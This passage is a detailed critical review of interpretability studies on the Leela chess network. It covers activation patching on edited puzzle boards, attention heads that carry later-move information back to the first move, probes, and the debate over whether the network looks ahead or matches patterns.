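At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest reduction in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the edited square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

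This comparison favours the other squares. The principal variation determines the 3rd move target square before any patching, while the comparison uses whichever of 61 squares proves most damaging after patching, possibly a different one for each puzzle. The count of 61 also assumes only one edited square, although an edit that moves a piece changes two. If the second edited square was among the "other" squares, it could have raised the 0.55 but not lowered it.

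The way the pairs are chosen accounts for part of this result. Each edit has to ruin the first move while barely changing the weaker network's output, which favours edits that spoil something later in the line. The two boards therefore probably differ in something about the later moves. Patching shows that Leela's output depends on this difference much more at the square where the piece will land two moves later than at any other square.

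The square where that piece starts has little effect, and Jenner and colleagues say they don't know why. The policy head uses both the starting and target squares of the first move, so one might have expected Leela to use both for later moves too.

### L12H12 and the piece movement heads

When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so this head is in the third layer from the end. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st move. In the g6 puzzle, that is the weight from h4 to g6.

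Setting this single weight to zero reduces the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together has a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. This fits the map of squares, in which the 3rd move target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move target square dominates after layer 12.

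The 10% is the upper end of a wide range. In most puzzles, cutting the connection has an effect of less than 1.5, so either the information reaches the first move's square by other routes or the decision depends less on that information. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads play a similar role, and the two later studies found candidates.

Finding L12H12 also depended on the pairs, since other edits might have made other heads stand out. The zeroing experiment is a partly independent check, because it uses no corrupted position but still uses the same selected puzzles.

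Jenner and colleagues used another zeroing experiment to study what happens to information about the third move before it reaches the first. They inspected attention patterns by hand and found what they call piece movement heads: 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When the third move is a rook move, they cut the connections out of its target square in all 29 rook heads, except the one back to the rook's starting square. Leela can still connect the two ends of the rook's move, but these heads can't carry information about what the rook would do from its new square.

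This intervention reduces the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. It is much larger than cutting one weight. For a rook, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total. But cutting the connections out of a random square, or out of the same square in heads for other pieces, has little effect, so the number of connections removed can't explain the drop.

For this experiment, Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move would still have consequences to work out. Their example of the experiment, the rook's move to h4 in the g6 puzzle, does not meet this condition because that line ends in checkmate on the third move.

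### How much the averages depend on sacrifices

The filters favour puzzles whose first two moves share a target square, and this raises the averages because all the effects above are stronger in those puzzles. The first two moves land on different squares in 17% of the filtered puzzles and 53% of the original ones. As a hypothetical example, if the effect at the 3rd move target square were half as large in puzzles with different targets, the filtered average of 1.88 would imply an effect of about 2.05 in puzzles with a shared target and 1.03 in the others. With the original proportions, the pattern would remain, but the average would fall by a fifth to about 1.5, even before allowing for other differences between filtered and ordinary puzzles.

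The map of squares looks similar in both groups, but the result for L12H12 differs. When the first two moves have different targets, cutting the one connection from the third move's square to the first move's does less damage than cutting the other 4,095, which also matter more in this group than in the dataset as a whole. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do a different job in these puzzles, and probably a less important one, because patching the whole head has a much smaller effect there.

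They also considered that the information might go to the second move's square instead of the first's, but these possibilities can't be told apart when the two squares are the same. In puzzles where the squares differ, cutting the connection from the third move's square to the second's had an even smaller effect than cutting the one to the first's.

### Patterns of target squares

Cruz divides the puzzles more finely by numbering the target squares in the order they first appear in the line. A square keeps its number if a later move lands there again. The targets in the g6 puzzle are g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. A line whose three moves land on three different squares has the label 123. The prefix is M if the line contains checkmate and N otherwise, so the g6 puzzle belongs to M112.

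When two successive moves land on the same square, the second is a capture. The labels therefore describe different kinds of play, and the patching results differ with them:

| Label | What happens in the line | Effect at the 3rd move target square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | largest | L12H12 |
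| 123 | all three moves land on different squares | intermediate | none |
| 122 | the player captures the piece with which the opponent replied | smallest | none |
| 111 | both sides capture in turn on one square | can't be separated from the effect at the 1st move target square | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching L12H12 in the 112 puzzles reduces the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in these four groups. L12H12 therefore stands out in the full dataset mainly because of one type of line, which the filters had made much more common. Cruz counts only lines of exactly three moves here, while Jenner and colleagues also put longer lines in these groups. The maps for 112 and 123 still look much the same in both studies.

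The edits may contribute to the ranking. In a 112 line the player has usually given something up, and the simplest way to ruin the sacrifice with a hidden change is to spoil the follow-up. In a 122 line, an edit can also ruin the first move by giving the opponent a better reply. The third move may then work as well as before, in which case patching its square should have little effect. Cruz doesn't report which move each edit spoils, so the plots can't separate a difference in Leela from a difference in the edits.

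Cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first in L12H12 also does more damage in mating puzzles (M112) than in non-mating ones (N112). The edits can't explain this difference, because the experiment doesn't use them. For L12H17, another head in the same layer, the effects in five-move lines are larger where there is no mate. In some puzzles, L12H12 attends mainly to the squares of a mating line even though Leela prefers a different move.

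### The fifth and seventh moves

In five-move puzzles, patching the square where the fifth move lands usually has some effect, but its size varies greatly with the label:

| Label | Last three moves | Effect at the 5th move target square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | the opponent captures on the third move's square, and the fifth move lands elsewhere | strong |
| 11234 | all three land on different squares | moderate |
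| 11233 | the fifth move captures the piece that just moved | barely visible |

This is the same order as for the third move in 112, 123 and 122, shifted by two moves. Cruz infers that Leela handles the third and fifth moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to a pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the line. This is supported by L12H12, a head that in 11223 puzzles carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of both the first and third moves.

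By the same reasoning, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move's square in 12334 puzzles, but the main source is the third move's square. In 12344 puzzles, the head's role is unclear. The rule for L12H17 also has exceptions. The main text limits it to lines that begin with a capture on the first move's square and whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares. However, the appendix lists 11222 and 12223 among the groups where the head matters most, and neither meets both conditions.

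Cruz analysed every group with at least 50 puzzles, which guards against cherry-picking. But the hypothesis about patterns came from the same plots used to support it, and some groups are small. New puzzles, with labels and predictions fixed in advance, would test the hypothesis better.

A weak effect at the fifth move's square also has two possible causes. Leela may not use information about the fifth move, or the edit may not change that information. If a pawn already makes the third move fail, there may be nothing relevant at the fifth move's square for patching to find. A researcher could sort the pairs with a chess engine by playing the first two moves on the edited board and checking whether the third still works. Pairs in which the third move works but the fifth fails would give the clearest measurement of the fifth.

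The evidence is weaker for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, counting from the one Leela has to choose. Cruz patched 2,200 seven-move puzzles and found a small effect in most groups, with large differences between them. Each seventh move lands on a square that none of the player's earlier moves uses, so the effect doesn't come from a shared target. However, the relaxed filters for these long lines let in some easier puzzles. Cruz describes the seventh move as close to the limit of what Leela can take into account.

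Probes give similar results. Jenner and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from Leela's activations, given the target square of the first. With activations from after layer 12, it was right in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same classifier on a network with random weights. For the seventh move's square, Cruz reports accuracy only slightly above what a probe achieves on a random network.

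### The missing replies

The opponent's moves hardly appear on the patching maps, and Cruz found no group in which the square of the second or fourth move has a clear effect of its own. Yet probes read these squares from Leela's activations with high accuracy in 12345 puzzles, most reliably around layer 13. Probes on a random network also do fairly well on the first two moves, so part of that accuracy comes from regularities in chess, but the trained network clearly holds more information about these squares than the random one.

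Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The opponent's best reply is usually obvious in their dataset, and making the network overlook it wouldn't make the first move look worse. If Leela no longer accounted for the capture on g6, the knight would seem safe there.

Another possible explanation is the design of the pairs. The pawn on h6 doesn't change Black's reply, which is forced on both boards. A representation of "pawn takes g6" could therefore be identical in both runs, and patching wouldn't reveal it even if Leela relied on it completely. The filters make this more likely because they select puzzles with obvious replies and then edits with subtle consequences.

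Edits that change the opponent's best reply but leave the player's two moves playable could test this. For example, a researcher could remove the pawn that makes the capture and leave another piece able to take the knight. If patches at the reply's square still had no effect, Leela's choice of the first move would probably not depend on a representation there. Such an edit might also change the weaker network's output, so the researcher would have to relax that filter.

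### Two candidate lines

To test whether Leela takes more than one line into account, Cruz used the 609 puzzles with two promising lines, A and B, and a single edit that ruins both. Cruz plots four groups of these puzzles, which contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, or 267 in total. Each group's label joins the patterns of the two lines. In 123425, for example, line A has targets 1, 2 and 3, and line B has targets 4, 2 and 5.

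In every plotted group, patching the square of B's first move raises the odds of A's first move, and patching the square of A's first move raises the odds of B's. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela weighs immediate alternatives. In the late layers, however, the policy head would produce this effect by itself, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45%, and other moves share the remaining 10%. A patch that reduces B to zero and leaves every other logit unchanged, including A's, raises A to 82% and increases its log odds by 1.7.

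Patching the square of B's third move often raises the odds of A's first move, although neither first move lands there. Leela's preference between the two first moves must therefore depend on something at the square of a later move in B. The effect is clearest in the groups where L12H12 matters most. That head passes information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between the lines.

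Given this separation, Leela could process the two lines independently, with the softmax making the only comparison at the end. A patch on B's third move would then lower the logit of B's first move, and A's probability would rise only because B's logit fell. Cruz reports log odds, which can't show whether A's own logit ever rises, but measuring the two logits separately would.

The selection also limits the result because it favours pairs of lines that depend on the same detail of the position. Cruz notes that in half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves have noticeably different probabilities.

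Cruz also wanted to study positions with two different first moves that both lead to mate in two with the 112 pattern. The Lichess collection didn't seem to contain any, so Cruz composed some by hand. On these boards, L12H12 also carried information from the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple cases. Such positions may be so rare that the network never learned to handle them, so they are weak evidence about how it compares lines in ordinary play.

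### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Leela solves, or at least comes close to solving, the puzzles described so far. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves partway through the network but gets wrong in its final output. To read a move from a middle layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the normalization steps, and apply the policy head to the result. This is a version of the logit lens, a method developed for language models.

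In one puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability is 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% in the output, where a rook move that gives up nothing leads with 40%. Sandmann and colleagues patched these puzzles in the same way as a set that Leela solves:

| | Solved in the output | Solved only at a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Puzzles with a valid edit | 20,670 | 7,460 |
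| Puzzles used for patching | 12,080 | 5,597 |
| Required effect of the edit on the correct move | probability falls below 10% | log odds fall by at least 1.0 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |

In both sets, the later moves' squares have a large effect in the middle and late layers, and this effect shrinks after layer 11 as the first move's target square becomes dominant. In L12H12, cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square has an effect of more than 1.5 in over 10% of the overridden puzzles, as in the original study.

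Patching and cutting have somewhat smaller effects in the overridden puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's low starting probability, which they say leaves fewer log odds to lose, but log odds have no lower limit. The edits probably also contribute to the smaller patching effects. A valid edit in the solved set lowers the correct move's log odds by at least 2.2 if the move starts at 50% or more, while an edit in the overridden set needs to lower them by only 1.0. Pairs with a smaller total difference would tend to give smaller patching effects even if Leela processed both sets identically. The edits can't explain the smaller effects of cutting a connection, which don't depend on them.

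The patching results also cover fewer puzzles than the headline counts. Sandmann and colleagues dropped every pair in which the edited square is also a target in the line, since an early effect there would be trivial. They also dropped lines in which a later move returns to the first move's square. The second exclusion presumably applies only to the player's own moves, because the opponent's reply lands on that square in most of the puzzles. They say that Jenner and colleagues made the same exclusions, but Jenner and colleagues' preprint doesn't mention them.

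In longer lines, Sandmann and colleagues also group the 3rd move target square with the targets of all later moves and take the largest effect in the group. This can make their curve for later moves higher than a curve for the third move alone, so its height isn't directly comparable with the 1.88 from the original study. The studies' agreement is more reliable on the curve's shape than on its height.

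A correct move at a middle layer may not come from look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in the overridden puzzles are captures. The rook sacrifice on g4 is one of these captures, and it already has a probability of 72% at layer 4, before L12H12 can contribute.

Sandmann and colleagues first counted the puzzles in which the third move's square matters. A puzzle passed if patching that square lowered the log odds by more than the 95th percentile of the same patch on a random square, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles did. A random square is an easy comparison because many squares have nothing to do with the tactics. Comparing against the largest effect among the other squares, as Jenner and colleagues did, would be stricter.

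They then took the 2,068 of these puzzles in which the correct move is still on top one layer before the output, and cut connections to see whether it stayed there:

| Connections cut | Correct move loses the top place |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first move's square in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third move's square to first move's square in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
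| The strongest other connection in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

The correct move often leads only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%, which explains why even the controls sometimes displace it, but the gap between the rows is still large. L13H3 partly duplicates the function of L12H12, so cutting only one head underestimates how much the decision depends on the connection. When puzzles where patching has no effect are included, cutting both heads displaces the correct move in 32.2% of 3,781 puzzles, compared with 8.4% for the control.

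L12H17 behaves similarly to L12H12 and L13H3, while cutting the same connection in L11H10 and L11H13 has no visible effect. This agrees with Cruz, who found that the latter two heads matter in some groups when patched, but that cutting connections between the squares of the line shows little about what they do.

In 63.4% of the overridden puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and is displaced only by the feed-forward step that follows. Steering Leela's activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovers the correct move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

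The patching results therefore don't depend on Leela choosing the right move in the end. They may still depend on the correct move being prominent at some layer, because Sandmann and colleagues didn't patch puzzles that Leela doesn't solve at any layer. If the third move's square mattered as much in those puzzles, the effect of patching it would be weak evidence that Leela had found the solution.

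### A removed pawn in a newer network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an edited board for a different purpose. They studied BT4, a stronger Leela network, by training sparse replacements for its layers. These replacements break the computation into many features, only a small share of which are active on any one square. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "the player's own pawn is here".

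In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. Removing White's own pawn from g2 raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%. The queen mates on h7 with or without that pawn, so the edit changes the network's top move but not the best move. The filters used in the other three studies would never select such an edit, because they keep only edits that make the clean board's best move less likely.

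Lin and colleagues put the pawn back and switched off the "own pawn" feature on g2, rather than copying activations from the edited board. This raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, which is about 96% of the effect of removing the pawn, measured in log odds. The close match isn't surprising, since the feature comes from the first layer and marks exactly the pawn that the edit removes.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn matters because it protects the queen on h3, so without it the network favours moving the queen. To test this, they steered a later feature related to queen exchanges, but this raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn raised it by 63. Most of the pawn's effect must take other routes through the network. Patching from the board without the pawn, one square and layer at a time, could help find them.

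## From a patching effect to a claim about look-ahead

Overwriting one square's activations in layer 10 often makes Leela much less likely to play the winning move, and that square is where a piece will land two moves later. From this result and two other kinds of evidence, Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead. The patching part of the argument rests on five premises:

1. The edit changes one tactical fact about the position.
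2. The 3rd move target square holds information about the future move.
3. The other squares on the board are a fair comparison.
4. A run that mixes activations from two boards shows how the network handles a real one.
5. Results from filtered puzzles apply to ordinary play.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. They studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. They also softened their wording slightly, from an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint's abstract to "clear evidence" in the version published at NeurIPS.

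### One edit, several changes

The pawn on h6 closes the h column, but it also changes the material balance, attacks a square (g5 if it is black, g7 if it is white) and may give the black king some shelter. Any of these changes could lower Leela's probability for the knight sacrifice, and patching would trace their effects together.

Averaging over many puzzles reduces this problem. The side effects differ between puzzles, since one edit adds a pawn and another moves a bishop, so the effects should spread over the board unless they happen to fall on the same square. The measured effect instead concentrates on the target square of the 3rd move.

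Placing the same pawn on a harmless square, where it leaves the best move unchanged, is a weak control because it barely changes Leela's output. The effect of patching h4 will probably be small whatever information the network stores there.

A better control would lower the odds of the sacrifice just as much but leave the rook's checkmate intact. For example, the edit could put Black's queen on a square where White can capture it. The sacrifice would still force mate, but Leela might give higher odds to taking the queen. If h4 holds information about whether the rook's move works, patching h4 from this board should have little effect. If the effect is as large as before, h4 responds to anything that lowers the odds of the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues generate such edits but reject them, and they report neither control.

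### What the third move's square holds

The square h4 is empty on both boards of the g6 pair. The network's activations at h4 might represent White's rook giving mate there two moves later. They might also represent something about the current board, such as whether the column above h4 is clear or whether Black guards the square.

A network could use such facts without representing any future move. In the LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) argues that Leela recognizes multi-move patterns on the present board, which include conditions about where pieces will need to go later. A network that recognized the g6 sacrifice this way would also have to check h4, so damaging h4 would spoil its answer too.

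Using several edits per position would narrow down what h4 holds. The table shows three edits that each prevent the mate in a different way. The bishop and the pawn on g4 are invented additions to the puzzle.

| Edit | Column clear between h4 and h7? | Can Black capture on h4? | Can White's rook reach h4? | Does the third move give mate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Add a pawn on h6 | no | no | yes | no |
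| Move Black's bishop to e7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Add a white pawn on g4 | yes | no | no | no |

If h4 holds only one of the facts about the current position, only one of the three edits should give a large patching effect there. If all three edits do, h4 holds either all these facts separately or something close to an evaluation of the rook's move. The published pairs can't distinguish these cases because each puzzle has only one edit.

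The piece movement heads provide the best existing answer to the objection that h4 holds only facts about the current position. Cutting connections out of the third move's target square does serious damage only in the heads that match the moving piece. In the g6 puzzle, no rook stands on h4 yet, and the h7 pawn still blocks the column, so a rook on h4 could threaten the king only after Black's capture. Leela therefore seems to use information about what this kind of piece could do from the target square.

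This still doesn't rule out a stored pattern, because a pattern for rook mates would also depend on which squares lie in line with h4, and the rook heads could supply that information. The experiment also covers only knights, bishops and rooks. Jenner and colleagues found weaker signs of heads for other pieces and suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining the rook and bishop heads.

### Reading the third move with a probe

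Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square from Leela's activations. The probe receives the target square of the first move, g6 in the example, and gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6)) + c

Here h(y) is the 768-number vector for square y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce this vector to 32 numbers, and c is a learned bias. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Excluding the bias, the probe has 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 parameters. Jenner and colleagues trained it on 70% of their puzzles, about 15,750, and tested it on the rest.

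The formula compares two squares the way an attention head does, because the researchers had noticed that g6 often attends to h4 in L12H12. They also report that the ordinary part of that head's attention score, without the smolgen term, is enough to identify the third move's target. The information is therefore in a form the head can use, which makes the probe more relevant than one that extracts a fact in a way the network never could.

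The first probe predicts this target square with 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on a network with random weights. Random guessing among the 64 squares would give 1.6%. A second probe predicts the piece's starting square, given the target.

The random network has the same architecture and receives the same board, so its low score shows that the probe can't compute the answer from the contents of each pair of squares alone. Training must therefore have given Leela features that make the third move easy to find. But the comparison provides little evidence about what these features are. The puzzles have one clear continuation by design, and a detector for the weak point in Black's position might identify h4 just as reliably as a representation of the rook's future move.

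The edited boards could also help test the probe. With a pawn on h6, White's best move after the knight sacrifice and the capture is probably no longer rook to h4. A researcher could run Leela on the board after those two moves to find what it would play, then check whether the probe predicts that move from the edited board before the sacrifice. If it does, the features track the consequences of the line. If the probe still predicts rook to h4, it may be reading a pattern that remains even when the combination fails. This result would be harder to interpret, since Leela may not compute a continuation for a sacrifice it has rejected. Jenner and colleagues tested the probe only on unedited puzzles.

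Leela also doesn't necessarily use a move that can be read from its activations. Cruz can read the opponent's replies from the activations, although patching the squares of those replies has no clear effect. Lower probe accuracy doesn't always mean a weaker representation, either. Sandmann and colleagues found lower accuracy on the puzzles that Leela solves only at a middle layer, but their probes on random networks also did worse on those puzzles, so the third moves are probably harder to predict in general.

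### Is the comparison with other squares fair?

The edited square h6 and the third move's target h4 are on the same column. An attention head that follows rook moves can carry the change from h6 to h4 in one layer. The activations on h4 might therefore differ between the boards simply because h4 is in line with the edit.

The comparison group provides some evidence that being in line with h6 doesn't fully explain the effect at h4. In this puzzle, the 61 other squares include h5, h7 and h8, which are on the same column, and h5 and h7 are closer to the edit than h4 is. If being in line with h6 were enough, one of these squares should often have as large an effect as h4. But on average, even the largest effect among the other squares is less than a third of the effect at the third move's target.

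But h4 is empty, in line with the edit, and reachable by White's rook in one move, a combination the other squares lack. A fair baseline would use squares that match h4 on all three properties, as well as on distance from the edit and the number of pieces attacking them. In the g6 puzzle no such square exists, because h4 is the only square where a rook on d4 can enter the h column, which is also why the rook goes there.

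The matching therefore has to use many puzzles at once. This needs no new patching, because the existing maps of 22,500 puzzles contain about 1.4 million layer 10 effects for the third move's target and the 61 other squares. A researcher could fit a regression that predicts each effect from the square's distance to the edit, the lines it shares with the edit and the first move's target, the pieces that attack it and what stands on it. If being the third move's target still increased the effect considerably after accounting for these properties, they couldn't explain the result.

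A simpler check would be to divide the puzzles by whether the edited square shares a row, column or diagonal with the third move's target. Two random squares do so about 36% of the time. If the proportion among the puzzles were much higher, and the effect disappeared in puzzles where the two squares don't share a line, geometry would be a serious problem. Jenner and colleagues report neither analysis.

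For attention connections, there is a closer match. Sandmann and colleagues cut the strongest other connection in L12H12, and this had much less effect. The comparison controls for the strength of the connection, but not for the positions of its two squares. They also report that in 61.6% of the puzzles that Leela solves only at a middle layer, cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

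### Two boards in one run

In the patched run, the vector on h4 comes from a board with a pawn on h6, while the vector on h6 comes from a board with h6 empty. No position produces these conflicting vectors together, so the later layers have never had to process them. Leela's odds for the right move might fall because the mixture disrupts those layers in some general way.

Patches on the other squares also mix the two boards, and most of them do little damage. This doesn't fully rule out mixing as the cause of the damage at h4, because the vector on a distant square may hardly differ between the boards, in which case patching it creates almost no conflict. The difference at h4 may be much larger.

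A researcher could separate the effect of the change's size from that of its content by measuring the distance between the clean and corrupted vectors on h4, then adding a random vector of that length to the clean one. If random changes of equal size did little, the damage would have to come from the particular difference between the boards. Sandmann and colleagues use a similar control in another experiment, comparing the effect of pushing Leela's activations in a chosen direction with that of pushing them in 50 random directions.

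Another check, possible with the existing results, is to compare the effect of patching one square with the total fall in log odds caused by the edit, which is what patching all 64 squares would produce. If patching h4 lowers the log odds by more than the edit does, part of the effect must come from mixing clean and corrupted activations. The average effect of 1.88 is below the minimum total of about 2.2 for each pair, but the effect could still exceed the total in some puzzles. Adding squares to the patch one at a time would also show how the effect changes as the mixture approaches the corrupted run.

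Cutting attention connections uses only the clean board, so it avoids the mixture. It still creates an artificial state, but a different one, and its results also point to the third move's square. If the mixture caused the patching effect, this agreement would need a separate explanation.

Later layers may also compensate for a patch, as components of language models sometimes do. Compensation makes effects look smaller, so it can't explain a large effect at h4. It is a bigger problem for negative results, such as the lack of effects for the opponent's replies and for the squares where pieces start. Cruz acknowledges that the method may miss effects spread over several components.

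Copying the clean vector for h4 into the run with the pawn on h6 would test the stronger claim that later layers use the information on h4 in place of the actual state of the column. None of the published maps shows results from patching in that direction.

### From puzzles to games

Results on the filtered puzzles can't show how often the look-ahead mechanism contributes to an ordinary move, because most positions in a game aren't puzzles and the filters removed nearly all of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues describe the role of look-ahead across all positions as an open question, and suggest that Leela may combine it with simpler heuristics.

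Some indirect evidence comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who had the network's layers play games against each other. They used their version of the logit lens to read a move from each layer, started the games from 200 opening positions and calculated a rating for each layer. The rating rose only from 993 to 1117 between layers 5 and 11, then reached 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

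The sharp rise begins in the layer that contains L12H12 and L12H17, and the next layer contains L13H3. All three heads appear to bring information about later moves back to the first move's square, which would fit with look-ahead contributing to ordinary games. However, each of these layers has 24 heads and a feed-forward part, any of which could cause the rise. The method also applies a policy head trained on the last layer to every layer, so it may underrate the earlier ones.

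A more direct test would be to replace L12H12's output with its output from unrelated positions throughout whole games, and then do the same for each of the other 23 heads in that layer. If replacing L12H12's output lowered the network's rating much more than replacing a typical head's, that would show that L12H12 matters in ordinary play. Even then, the head might serve a different function there, as it seems to when the first two moves land on different squares.

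A second approach would be to apply the patching to positions sampled from games, using a chess engine to find the best line in each. Many of these positions would have no single clear continuation, so the results would be noisier. But the share of positions with a clear effect would give an estimate of how common the mechanism is.

### Look-ahead without search

Look-ahead along one line and search over several lines are easy to confuse. Jenner has described an intermediate case, in which a network examines one promising line, finds that the line fails and falls back on a safe move without examining any other line. That network would look ahead but arguably not search.

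Edited boards could test whether a network searches properly or simply adds up signs of danger around the king. In a search, White needs only one winning continuation on each of its turns, but its plan has to work against every Black reply. Suppose White has two different mates after the knight sacrifice and Black's capture. An edit that prevents only one of them leaves the sacrifice as good as before, so a network that searched properly should still play it. A network that added up signs of danger would give the sacrifice a lower score after either mate was removed.

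Cruz found ten puzzles in which, after the same first two moves, either of two third moves gives mate. In the one puzzle plotted as an example, both third moves supported the first move through head L12H12, though the head's contribution was small. This looks more like adding the support from both continuations than selecting the best one, but one head in one puzzle is very little evidence. Later layers could still treat one mate as sufficient.

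The corresponding test for Black would give Black a second reply to the sacrifice. If that reply refutes the sacrifice, Leela should not play it, even when the first reply still allows mate.

### The value head on composed problems

The author p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems rather than positions from games, to look for what chess players call calculation: playing out moves mentally and judging the resulting position. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value head should also give a high probability of winning. If it recognizes a promising type of move without finding the mate, that probability may not be high.

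The starting collection had 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. Of these, p.b. kept the 1,895 with only one winning move, because the task in many compositions is to find the fastest win in a position that is easily won anyway. The final set included 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves by the attacker.

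Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Overall, it solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Its estimated winning probability averaged around 40% on the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and around 30% on those it missed. In solved problems where White was far behind in material, the average fell to almost zero, even though White had a forced win.

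In the post, p.b. concludes that Leela's strength comes mostly from pattern recognition. The results allow for some look-ahead in some problems, but p.b. considers it ruled out that deliberate calculation contributes substantially to that strength.

One of the original researchers replied that the problems may be too hard. Leela may often choose the right first move because it looks natural, without finding the reason it works. The original study reduced such lucky guesses by removing puzzles that the weaker network solves. The reply also conceded that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. According to p.b., filtering the test problems with a weaker network would have drawn a different criticism, that they were chosen because networks of this kind do badly on them.

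The length of the mates gives this reply some support. A mate in n takes 2n − 1 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead fades around the seventh move, which is the last move of a mate in four. A mate in nine takes 17 moves, so if Leela picks the right first move there, it probably hasn't found the mate. Leela's success on long mates shows that it can often choose well without calculating to the end, but it doesn't show how Leela chooses in short ones.

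Comparing only mates in two, three and four would be a better test, but p.b. suggests that short compositions may have more surprising first moves, which would distort that comparison too. Counting a problem as solved only when Leela finds all the attacker's moves would remove many lucky guesses.

The Lichess puzzle results support both sides. The average winning probability is about 41 percentage points higher on the filtered puzzles that Leela solves than on those it solves only at a middle layer, a much larger gap than p.b. found. Patching the third move's square or L12H12 also affects both the policy head and the value head, which suggests that the two heads share information about the combination.

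But the low average in the second group, 21.6%, fits poorly with a strong claim about look-ahead. In these puzzles a middle layer favours the right move, and the third move's square usually matters, yet the value head rates the player's chances as low until the move has been played. Sandmann and colleagues report that in 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gives the player better chances after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. A network that had reliably worked out the line should not need to receive the next position before giving the player good chances.

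### Patterns, general procedures and unfamiliar positions

Cruz writes that the results can't determine whether Leela's behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". More patching of the same kind probably won't settle this, because both explanations require information about h4 to reach g6. They differ mainly in what the network should do on unfamiliar positions.

In the discussion under the original post, p.b. proposed removing one tactical theme from the data that teaches a network to predict forced mates, while leaving it in the data that teaches the network to choose moves. The network would then learn which moves to play but never see an example of that theme labelled as a forced mate. It should still recognize these mates if it can follow the moves to their end, but fail if it relies on stored patterns for recognizing mates.

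Jenner replied that the result would depend on how broad the missing theme was and how much the two outputs shared. A network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4 and apply this only to h4, or it might apply it to the whole h-file, to any rook mate, or even to attacks on a queen. Each of these rules would be more general than the last, with no clear point at which pattern recognition became look-ahead.

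Jenner thinks the attention results favour mechanisms shared by many types of position. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to a similar sequence of captures at different points in a line also supports this. A separate memorized response for each position wouldn't explain why the same head appears so often. But a fully general procedure should have found both mates on the boards Cruz composed by hand, and Leela sometimes missed both, even in fairly simple positions.

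The dispute between Jenner and p.b. is therefore smaller than the title of the critical post suggests, because Jenner and colleagues didn't claim that Leela performs search and p.b. doesn't rule out occasional look-ahead. They still disagree about what a learned algorithm would look like. In p.b.'s view, a network that learned a real search procedure should need less stored knowledge, so at some point in training it should replace many patterns with that procedure. In reply, the original study's side accepts that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but doesn't assume that such a replacement would happen.

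p.b. also suggested training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which White and Black cooperate to checkmate one king. If Leela has a general procedure for following moves, it should learn these faster than if it relies on stored patterns from ordinary chess. Both sides of the discussion expected the result to be hard to interpret, since many simple chess features would also be useful for helpmates.

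### When the mechanism doesn't decide the move

Even if all five premises hold, they don't show that Leela plays the move its look-ahead supports. A move's log odds can fall a long way without changing which move ranks first, and they can fall for a move that never ranked first in the output. Sandmann and colleagues argue that in the 8,648 puzzles Leela solves only at a middle layer, its look-ahead works normally but a learned preference for safe play then overrides the result.

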